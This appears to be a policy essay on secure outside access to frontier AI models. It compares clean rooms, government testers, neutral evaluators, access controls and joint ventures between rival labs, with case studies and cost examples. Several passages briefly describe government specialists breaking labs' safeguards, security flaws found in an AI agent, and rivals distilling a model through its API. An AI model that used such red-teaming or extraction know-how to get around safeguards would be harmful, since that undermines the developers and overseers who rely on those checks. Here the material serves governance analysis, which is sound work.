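The New York rules cover paper, devices and files in detail, but not what an inspector may work on afterwards. Such a restriction was hardly needed, because a newspaper's lawyers don't build language models. Microsoft had also marked the data for "attorneys' eyes only", which normally keeps material away from the opposing company's own staff. A rival lab's inspectors, however, could use what they had read when they returned to their own work.

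### Trouble in OpenAI's room

According to the publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), the inspection of OpenAI's data went badly. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. It offered to let the publishers search the data themselves on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, where the law firms for the Times and the Daily News group had no offices. The court agreed to this arrangement.

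The publishers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024 its engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the publishers' machines. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* called the erasure accidental and reported that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a settings change the publishers had requested. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

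In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI and make it pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the room. They argue, relying on an OpenAI witness's testimony in April, that OpenAI could search its data all along and had searched it for their articles. Much of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of their filing. OpenAI had said in 2025 that the internal tool the publishers had identified did not do what they were asking for. In March the judge had put off an earlier request for sanctions and, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of ChatGPT's output.

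Two labs that had chosen to work together would probably behave better than opponents in a lawsuit. But the owner of a clean room still supplies the computers, approves the software and can break the tools by accident or on purpose. It also knows far more than its visitors about what a search could find. The publishers faced the same problems but could complain to a judge, whereas a visiting lab would have only its contract and the threat of closing its own clean room in return.

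Output review caused a separate dispute. The publishers wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI said it would push to let the Times see them only in a secured environment, to protect users' privacy. When the court ordered OpenAI to hand them over, the company first ran an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions. The judge put the number of logs at about 15.4 million, which is more than 1,200 redactions per log, and called the result unusable. In a safety inspection, the owner would have a similar excuse to remove too much, and a visitor who can't see the removed text can't easily prove it.

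### Government testers inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have given their deepest known outside access to governments. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the two labs' continuing voluntary work with the British institute and its American counterpart at NIST. The British institute's specialists try to break the labs' safeguards so that the labs can fix them. Both labs gave the institute "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of how the safeguards work. Those details are what a rival would most want to know about the safeguards, and a tester using an ordinary API has to guess them.

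The companies published most of the details themselves. OpenAI reports that the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and that it fixed them within one business day. The arrangement evidently helps the labs, but it leaves the public to learn about flaws largely from the companies whose products had them.

Governments are safe inspectors because they don't sell a competing model and can punish their own staff for leaks. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets commits a crime. Governments can also offer something in return, such as specialists in weapons and intelligence whom a company can't hire. Labs have another reason to cooperate, since a company that turns away a government's testers may face stricter laws.

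In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, under the plan for employee-level access that Mint described. They would pick up far more tacit knowledge than visitors to a reading room, and logs and print requests would not record it.

What evaluators could achieve would depend on who employed them and what they could publish. An evaluator on the lab's payroll would risk her job by embarrassing it. One employed by an outside body would be more independent, but the body might send her to a competitor the following year. The lab would also want to check her reports for trade secrets, and could use the check to remove criticism. One remedy, suggested by the New York rules on extracts, is to give the lab a fixed number of days to object, require it to state its reasons, and let someone else decide.

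### Which access gives the most away

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to sort out what a lab risks with each kind of access. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI labs. The framework takes Charnock and colleagues' black-box, grey-box and white-box grades and adds a matrix that sets eight kinds of access against possible harms, most of them rated low, medium or high. These are the ratings that bear most directly on appropriation:

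| What the outsider may use | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | Low |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Medium | High |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium |

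Access to training data is the only kind rated high for rebuilding a model's abilities, because the data reveals the methods and data pipeline behind the model. A lab that guards its weights but lets a rival browse its training data may therefore be protecting the wrong asset. Test results, which labs often treat as harmless, get a medium rating because they show what a model can do and the direction of its developers' work. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Nobody can yet check them against real incidents, because incidents involving outside evaluators are rarely public.

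For each risk, the framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, it recommends enclaves, environments that block exports, staff screening and logs of every session. To guard against rebuilding, it recommends limiting access to what each person needs, reviewing the evaluator's queries, and signing contracts with non-compete clauses and a ban on collecting outputs for distillation. It also recommends that accounts expire automatically. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, but evaluators share responsibility for the contracts and nearly all the procedures.

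That division of labour suits a developer and a small evaluation company. It suits rivals less, because Hurel and colleagues list competitors among the likely attackers for model theft, rebuilding and tampering. The framework also leaves out access by government regulators.

Two cited incidents show how trusted outsiders can leak material unintentionally. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A contractor working on Anthropic's models left a list of websites to use in fine-tuning in a folder that anyone online could open. Clean-room rules about devices and copies might have prevented both leaks, since the outsiders had files they could pass on.

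### What an inspector remembers

In a 1980 case between the Federal Trade Commission and Exxon, an American appeals court observed that people find it very hard to ignore part of what they know, however honest they are. A researcher who has read a rival's training recipe may steer her own team away from an approach that failed for the rival without realising that the recipe influenced her, and nobody could prove where the idea came from. Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by controlling who inspects the material and what work they do afterwards.

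Companies that plan to merge, for example, remain competitors until the merger closes, and competition law limits what they can tell each other about prices and customers. They appoint a clean team of outside consultants, retired managers or staff with no role in sales to study both companies' figures. Lawyers check the team's reports so that only totals and averages reach the executives. If the merger falls through, team members may have to stay out of certain jobs for some months. The drawback is that executives must decide from summaries. A lab using a clean team would face the same difficulty, as it does with an enclave that releases only scores.

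Software companies separate the people who study an existing program from the people who write its replacement. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell a substitute for the BIOS, the basic start-up software of IBM's personal computer, without copying IBM's code. One group studied IBM's program and wrote a description of what it did. A second group, which had never seen the program, wrote new software from the description. Compaq had used a similar method, reportedly at a cost of about $1 million.

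This separation protects less than AI labs would need. Copyright covers the wording of a program, not the ideas in it, so Phoenix could pass every useful idea through the wall as long as it held back the code. Labs want to keep the ideas from getting out, so a reviewer would have to judge whether a finding such as "the model hides its reasoning after this stage of training" is a safety result or part of the training recipe, and it may well be both.

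Cooling-off periods restrict the work inspectors can do after a visit. The federal court for Northern California offers a standard clause for patent cases that bars anyone who has read an opponent's confidential technical material from writing patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. A lab could similarly promise to keep its inspectors off training work for a year after a visit.

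Rapid progress makes such a promise more useful in AI than in most industries. Bucknall and colleagues cited a pace at which computing needs halve every eight months. At that pace, a training recipe that a researcher memorised today would need 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much computing power as the newest one after a year, and eight times as much after two years. The most valuable secrets may lose value more slowly, though, since a list of failed approaches stays useful for as long as other people might try them.

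Inspection burdens the lab that sends the inspectors, because the researchers who can judge a rival's training methods are the ones it needs to work on its own. Losing three of them for a year may do the lab more harm than the inspection is worth. If it sends people it can spare, they will probably find less.

The promise also has to come from the lab, not only from its staff. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most clauses that stop employees from joining another company. A lab could agree to keep an inspector off certain projects, but if she resigned and joined a third lab, neither her old lab nor the lab she inspected could easily stop her from working on training there. They could still sue her for taking trade secrets, but would have to prove that she had used them.

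| Remedy | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | Who learns the secret | Findings reach the engineers second-hand |
| Cooling-off period | What an inspector does next | The lab loses skilled people for months |
| Output review | What leaves the room | Delay, and a chance to hide bad news |

None of these remedies removes the knowledge, so each lab has to trust the other to follow them inside its own offices, where an outsider can't look. A joint venture agreement like the one between Sumitomo and Read Rite goes further by specifying where the people work.

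### A neutral party in the middle

Documented cases of deep access have involved governments and independent evaluators, while OpenAI and Anthropic, in their own exchange, gave each other little more than public API access with relaxed filters. The labs appear to rely on who the inspector is at least as much as on rooms, logs and contracts. A government tester remembers what she has seen, just as a rival's engineer would, but she has no competing product to use it in. The success of these arrangements is therefore weak evidence that clean rooms would make it safe to admit a rival. Competition law may also discourage inspections between rivals, since engineers who share plans for unreleased products invite questions about whether their companies are still competing.

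A neutral evaluator can still use some of a rival's expertise. If Anthropic gave its private prompts to a government institute, the institute could run them on OpenAI's model and tell OpenAI what went wrong. Anthropic would learn nothing about the model's internals, and OpenAI would see only the prompts that the institute chose to show. A shared evaluator would also reduce the number of exposures. If five labs all inspected each other, there would be 5 × 4 = 20 cases of one lab seeing another's secrets, but if one evaluator inspected all five, there would be only five cases of the evaluator seeing a lab's secrets.

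But all five would meet in one organisation. The evaluator would become the best place to steal or hire from. The people able to judge a frontier model often come from the labs and may return to them. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Assigning separate staff to each lab would reduce the danger, but an evaluator with a few dozen specialists would hardly have enough people to do so.

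Economists would recognise such an evaluator as a form of governance. In a 1979 article, Oliver Williamson called it trilateral governance, in which two parties remain separately owned and rely on an outside expert to judge performance and settle disputes. He thought it suited dealings that are important but too infrequent to justify setting up a dedicated company. A major safety test once or twice a year fits that description better than a continuous research programme.

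The outsider's authority depends on the parties' consent unless a law grants it. Labs work with the British and American institutes voluntarily, so a lab that disliked their findings could stop cooperating. Judge Wang could order OpenAI to hand over its logs, but the publishers still spent years arguing about what they received. An evaluator without such powers needs a contract that sets out its access in advance and discourages withdrawal, for example by requiring a lab that leaves to say so publicly.

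An inspector's neutrality also depends on whose models it tests. According to Hurel and colleagues, the American centre's mandate changed in 2025 to focus on national security, including hidden dangers in AI systems from adversary countries. OpenAI and Anthropic can treat the centre as impartial between them, but DeepSeek could not be expected to see it as neutral. Labs from rival countries would have to find another inspector or create one that both governments trusted.

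## What a joint venture does that access controls do not

No two labs founded a company together in any of the AI cases, so the evidence on what a joint venture adds comes from older industries. Much of it comes from agreements that Sampson quotes from company filings. The table below compares joint ventures and access controls by function.

| Function | What access controls supply | What a joint venture supplies | Cases |
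|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping copying | A barrier around weights and prompts, but not around answers | A reason not to copy, but no barrier | Google's staff could not read AVERI's prompts in the enclave, but three Chinese companies took millions of answers through Anthropic's API |
| Detecting copying | Usage logs, which an enclave may remove | Duties to disclose, and staff who see the partner at work | Anthropic traced MiniMax through its request data |
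| Aligning incentives | The threat of ending access | A loss for both owners if the venture suffers | OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor |
| Drawing out effort | Very little | Staff whom a parent company can't freely call back | Sumitomo sent employees to its venture with Read Rite |
| Deciding what the contract left open | The model's owner decides, or both sides must approve new code | A board and a manager | Anthropic ended OpenAI's access, while SICPA and Flex voted in a joint committee |
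| Settling disputes | A cut-off, or a court | Private procedures agreed in advance | Publishers took OpenAI back to the judge over its inspection room |
| Dividing results | Delivery of the output to an agreed recipient | A company that can own the results | AVERI alone received Gemini's answers |
| Moving tacit knowledge | Almost nothing, by design | Colleagues who work on one site | Anthropic's testers made errors because they didn't know OpenAI's tools |

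### Theft and its detection

Access controls are better than a joint venture at stopping a partner from copying. A venture shows the partner's engineers more, and counts on their employer's stake in the venture to stop it from using what they learn elsewhere. Suppose a lab owns a share *s* of the venture and could gain *g* by doing something that costs the venture *D*. If nothing else restrains the lab, its stake is enough only when

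*s* × *D* ≥ *g*

A lab that owns half of a joint venture and could gain $100 million by taking its secrets would stay honest only if the venture stood to lose at least $200 million as a result. A chip venture with a factory and customers may have that much to lose. A venture that only studies safety sells nothing, so a lab could take the venture's secrets without greatly reducing the value of its own stake.

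Two labs could create a similar incentive by contract. Each could deposit $100 million with a bank and forfeit it after a proven theft. A joint venture doesn't need that proof, because a thief that owns part of the shared company loses money if the theft lowers the company's value.

Economists disagree about whether ownership helps detect cheating. Oxley and Sampson argued that it does, because joint owners have to disclose information to each other. Grossman and Hart (*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, 1986) assume that ownership by itself doesn't let a company observe anything new. A company can audit its own subsidiary, but it could also write the same audit into a contract with a separate firm. Grossman and Hart concede that the right to audit may sometimes belong to the owner because the contract doesn't mention it.

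If labs know beforehand what cheating would look like, they can write usage logs and inspections into a contract, so detection is a weak reason to form a joint venture. But engineers who share an office with the partner's staff might notice something nobody thought to log.

### Who decides what the contract left open

Grossman and Hart define ownership as residual control rights, meaning control over everything that a contract hasn't specifically given away. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The book then looks likely to sell more than that, but the contract doesn't cover a second print run. Because the printer owns the press, the printer decides whether to do one.

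The publisher and the printer can still bargain, and in Grossman and Hart's model they always reach the deal with the largest total benefit still available to them. But the printer gets a larger share than if the publisher had owned the press. The publisher can foresee this, so it will invest less in anything that depends on that printer.

A lab that studies a rival's model is in the publisher's position. Suppose it could spend $6 million on tools that work only with that model and expects findings worth $10 million. With guaranteed access, it would make $4 million. But once it has spent the money, the rival can threaten to end access and demand half the value of the findings. That would leave the lab with $5 million, less than the tools cost, so it doesn't build them.

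Guaranteed access also has a drawback, because the owner loses any control that the tester gains. If a rival could insist on testing every unreleased model, the owner would have less reason to build the internal tools that make a model easy to study. Grossman and Hart conclude that one side should have control when the gain to its work exceeds the harm to the other side's. A frontier model costs far more to build than the tools for testing it, so in most tests the owner should probably keep control, as it does with an API. For a jointly developed training method, both labs' work matters about equally, so neither is the obvious choice to hold control.

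A joint venture with equal votes gives each side a veto, so it doesn't solve the problem in the example. A rival that could block the project from a joint committee could demand the same $5 million. An enclave that runs only code both labs have approved gives each lab a similar veto.

A joint venture adds a manager who can act between the owners' votes. When Parlex, an American maker of flexible circuit boards, formed a venture with Shanghai Radio Factory, the venture appointed and paid a general manager. The manager ran daily operations, set prices, could sign contracts, and settled major issues in consultation with a deputy, so many surprises never reached the owners. In an enclave, by contrast, even a small change to a test requires new code and another round of approval.

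Ventures also tend to settle disputes privately. Sampson explains that their founding agreements specify less than ordinary alliance contracts do. A court therefore has little evidence of what the partners intended, so the partners agree on their own procedures. Labs could write an arbitration clause into a testing contract, but an arbitrator, like a court, would need some agreed terms to apply.

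The evidence for the theory of residual rights is indirect. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, Antràs surveys the theory's use in international trade research and calls the empirical work suggestive. That research concerns which suppliers a multinational company chooses to own, a very different setting from a safety project between two labs.

### Who keeps the results

An enclave can send its output to one lab and withhold it from the other, but it can't determine who owns an invention that a researcher later bases on that output. Labs can settle ownership by contract, without a joint venture. Ramtron and ULVAC did this when they worked together on equipment for making memory chips. Each kept the technology it already had, and they agreed to own in equal shares whatever either invented during the alliance.

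A joint venture can own assets itself until the partners dissolve it. Grossman and Hart see the main difference between an employed insurance agent and an independent one as who owns the client list. For two labs, the comparable asset might be a collection of prompts that made their models misbehave. If one lab owns the collection, it can keep using it after the partnership ends and deny it to the other. A joint venture would keep ownership shared, though the labs could also publish the collection so that neither could deny it to the other.

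### Effort and know-how

Partners can also cheat by doing too little. Suppose two labs develop a safety method and share its value equally. If *e₁* and *e₂* are the efforts they put in, let the method be worth 10(*e₁* + *e₂*) and let each lab's effort cost it 5*e²*, all in millions of dollars. The first lab receives half the value, so it chooses *e₁* to maximise

5(*e₁* + *e₂*) − 5*e₁²*

The first lab's best choice is *e₁* = 0.5, and the second lab chooses the same effort. Together they make $10 million and spend $2.5 million, leaving $7.5 million. If both had chosen an effort of 1, they would have made $20 million and spent $10 million, leaving $10 million, so free-riding loses them a quarter of the possible gain.

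Splitting ownership equally does not fix this, because each lab still receives only half the value of its own effort. A venture can help by controlling the people and money that the partners contribute. Sumitomo could not freely recall the employees it sent to its venture with Read Rite. In another venture, eNote.com and Seafont each put in $250,000, which the venture could spend only on its approved business plan.

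Contracts can also do some of this. ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq each promised at least five employees to a joint product team without forming a company. But a minimum headcount doesn't ensure talent, and a lab could honour either a contract or a joint venture agreement by sending people it didn't need. Sampson adds that free-riding by one partner may encourage the other to do the same.

Access controls do very little to ensure that a lab puts effort into the shared research. An enclave could prove that the lab had run the agreed program, but not that its best researchers had thought about the problem.

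Joint ventures also help partners learn from each other. Frankort, Friedmann and Kavusan (2026), in *Managing Alliance Portfolio Interdependencies for Innovation*, explain that a venture's staff from both parent companies tend to work in the same place, which helps them learn tacit knowledge from one another. Tighter control over the staff's duties and movements also limits leaks outside the agreed field.

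Frankort and colleagues studied around 600 research alliances that about 140 American biotechnology firms formed between 1996 and 2000. The firms tended to use a contract when a new partner offered resources similar to those they already got from other partners, and a joint venture when the new resources complemented the old ones. This is partly because existing partners worry about losing the firm's attention and about the new partner learning their secrets. In one case they cite, a pharmaceutical company accused its biotech partner of passing technology from their alliance to third parties.

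Anthropic already has a partner in Google, one of its investors, and a joint venture with OpenAI would bring it similar resources. If AI labs follow the biotech pattern, Anthropic would choose a contract instead, even if a venture would make it easier for its engineers to learn from OpenAI's.

### Access as a source of power

Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* that regulating access to a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a talented person, can motivate people better than ownership can. An owner has power over a machine whether or not he learns to use it well, but someone who only has access gains power by becoming valuable to the people who need the machine to produce something. Rajan and Zingales add that ownership can weaken the incentive to specialise.

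This suggests that a lab could motivate a rival's testers without a joint venture by giving them early access to its models for as long as they kept producing useful tests. The risk of losing access would give the testers a reason to do good work that a half share in a company wouldn't.

Grossman and Hart's theory predicts that the same testers would invest too little, because the model's owner could cut them off after they had specialised. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the owner needs them. If Anthropic's testers found faults in GPT models that nobody else found, OpenAI would lose those findings by removing them. If several outside groups could do the job equally well, specialising would give Anthropic no bargaining power. A tester that keeps finding embarrassing faults might be valuable to the public but unwelcome to the model's owner.

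Joint ventures, like labs, have less power over people than over machines. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, by Rajan and Zingales, describes how investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left and was able to take key executives and some important clients with him because the investors did not own the relationships that made the agency valuable.

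Rajan and Zingales also cite a finding that the founders of 71% of the companies on a list of young, fast-growing American firms had exploited an opportunity created by their previous employer. A safety venture's researchers could likewise leave with what they had learned from both labs. Rajan and Zingales suggest giving employees shares only if they stay. A venture without revenue has no valuable shares to offer, so the parent labs would have to offer their own.

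Their 1998 theory also explains why a third party might own the critical resource. If two labs built their tests around a neutral host's machines, neither could use ownership of the machines to get better terms from the other. But the host could raise its price once both labs depended on it.

### Do safeguards replace or reinforce each other?

*Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) reports a survey of companies that bought information services. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also relied more on trust, shared information and cooperation, and the combination helped to improve performance. Many researchers have argued the opposite, that formal contracts signal suspicion and encourage the selfish behaviour they are supposed to prevent. If that were so, a lab that added more detailed rules might damage a good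 working relationship. One reason contracts and trust can work together is that a contract makes expectations clear, while a good relationship helps the partners deal with what the contract left out.

Access controls may work with trust in a similar way. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI combined API access with an early exchange of results. But Poppo and Zenger looked at contracts rather than technical barriers, and the buyers and suppliers they studied had less reason to fear each other than rival labs do.

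Studies of modularity in software outsourcing are a closer parallel to access controls. A modular system is divided into parts that connect through fixed interfaces, so a team can build one part without knowing how the others work. *Does technological modularity substitute for control?* (Tiwana, 2008) examines 120 outsourcing alliances and distinguishes process control, which governs how the partner works, from outcome control, which governs what it delivers. Modularity and both kinds of control improved performance. In more modular projects, process control made less difference, but outcome control mattered just as much.

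Tiwana's *Does interfirm modularity complement ignorance?* (2008) studied 209 alliances between American companies and software firms in Russia, Ireland and India. Partners in modular projects needed to share less knowledge, so a client could keep more of its knowledge private and still get useful work.

An API is a modular boundary of this kind because it lets a lab test a model without knowing how the model works or supervising its owner's engineers. Tiwana's first study implies that both labs still need to check the results, which Google could not do in the enclave pilot. Labs that use enclaves to hide prompts would need another way to check results, such as having a neutral reviewer read a sample of the failures.

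Tiwana and Keil (2009), in *Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects*, compared 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones. Managers tried to use more controls on the outsourced projects, but controls improved performance only in the internal ones. Controls may therefore work better when the people applying them also have authority over the staff. A joint venture provides some of that authority, though it falls between the two kinds of project they compared.

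### A worked choice between three forms

The following example uses invented figures to show when each form is cheapest. A project exposes an asset worth *V*, and the labs can choose between:

- a contract alone, with no set-up cost and a 5% chance that the partner takes the asset;
- a contract with access controls, which cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 1%;
- a joint venture, which costs $20 million and reduces it to 0.5%.

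The expected cost of each is its set-up cost plus the expected loss:

contract = 0.05*V*

controls = $2 million + 0.01*V*

venture = $20 million + 0.005*V*

The contract and the controls cost the same when 0.04*V* = $2 million, so *V* is $50 million. The controls and the venture cost the same when 0.005*V* = $18 million, so *V* is $3.6 billion. Access controls are the cheapest choice between these two values.

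Now suppose the research needs deep access, for example to the model's internal signals and training records. The controls then let more information through, and the risk under them rises to 4%. The venture's risk may also rise, because direct competitors can use almost anything they learn in it.

| Assumptions | Contract cheapest | Controls cheapest | Venture cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Below $50 million | $50 million to $3.6 billion | Above $3.6 billion |
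| Deep access: controls' risk 4% | Below $200 million | $200 million to $514 million | Above $514 million |
| Deep access, and venture's risk 2% | Below $200 million | $200 million to $900 million | Above $900 million |
| Deep access, and venture's risk 4% | Below $200 million | Above $200 million | Never |

With ordinary access, a joint venture is never the cheapest choice if its own risk of a leak is 1% or higher. Its advantage comes entirely from leaking less than access controls do. Oxley and Sampson found evidence that rivals prefer to share less, which is a reason to doubt that a venture will always leak less.

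The example assumes the contract's risk stays at 5% even with deep access, which is probably too low. If that risk rose to 10%, the threshold above which the controls are cheaper than the contract would fall from $200 million to about $33 million.

The comparison also counts only theft. Suppose the joint work could be worth $60 million after costs, and free-riding wastes a quarter of that, or $15 million, unless the labs form a venture. The venture's net cost then falls from $20 million to $5 million. With deep access and a 0.5% risk of theft under the venture, the contract is cheapest if a theft would cost less than about $111 million, and the venture is cheapest above that. The controls are never cheapest in that case, but with ordinary access they still are for losses between $50 million and $600 million. The need for joint effort can therefore matter more than the risk of theft in choosing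 a venture, if the venture actually produces that effort.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI labs, and *V* is also hard to estimate. *V* should include only the value of what the partner could take in that project, not of everything the lab owns.

### Four projects

Tests of how a released model behaves, such as the 2025 exchange, expose little, and *V* is probably well below $50 million, so a contract and an ordinary API are enough. Tests of hacking or programming skill expose more and would justify a usage cap and a log review. Neither kind of test needs a joint board, because the labs can specify the work in advance and finish it within weeks.

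Private benchmarks are harder to value. If a set of prompts cost $5 million to write, a contract with a 5% risk of misuse has an expected cost of $250,000, far less than a $2 million enclave. If the labs reuse the enclave for ten tests, its set-up cost falls to $200,000 a test, and a 1% risk of misuse adds $50,000, making the total the same as the contract's. The replacement cost understates the harm, since a lab that secretly trained on the prompts could make a dangerous model look safe. A joint venture would add little, because the main need is to keep one party from reading a file.

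To study a model's internals, researchers need access to assets that may be worth billions of dollars. If they can write their questions as programs, the owner can run the approved programs on its own machines or in an enclave, and the risk of a leak may stay near 1%. For exploratory research, which needs deep access, the example seems to favour a joint venture for any asset worth more than $514 million, but only if the venture leaks much less than the controls. That seems unlikely when a rival's engineers work with the model every day. A neutral evaluator with deep access is probably a better choice, even though the project would get the rival's expertise only second-hand.

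Time pressure is another reason to avoid a venture in this case. Sampson notes that partners in a hurry may accept more hazard because a contract lets them decide faster. If a lab wants outside researchers to examine a model a month before release, it can't wait for two companies to appoint a board.

Access controls help least when labs develop a safety training method together. Suppose two labs want to train models not to deceive their users. Their researchers would have to share failed experiments and practical know-how, and decide what to try next when the results surprised them. No interface can do this for them, and each lab would be tempted to keep its best people on its own products. A joint venture with its own staff, manager and computing budget at least partly addresses all of these problems.

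The labs could still reduce what they expose by having the joint team develop the method on an open model that neither lab needs to protect. Each lab could then apply the method privately to its own models. The partners would share know-how about the method but not their weights or commercial training recipes. The method might work less well on a frontier model than on the open one, and each lab would have to solve that problem without the other's help.

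Labs also need not start by forming a company. Frankort and colleagues describe a theory that firms avoid arrangements that are costly to reverse while a project's prospects are uncertain. Two labs could first sign a contract that commits named researchers to a joint team for six months, and form a venture only if the work proved valuable enough to continue for years. The contract would need to give someone authority to redirect the team, or the labs would have to renegotiate after each surprise.
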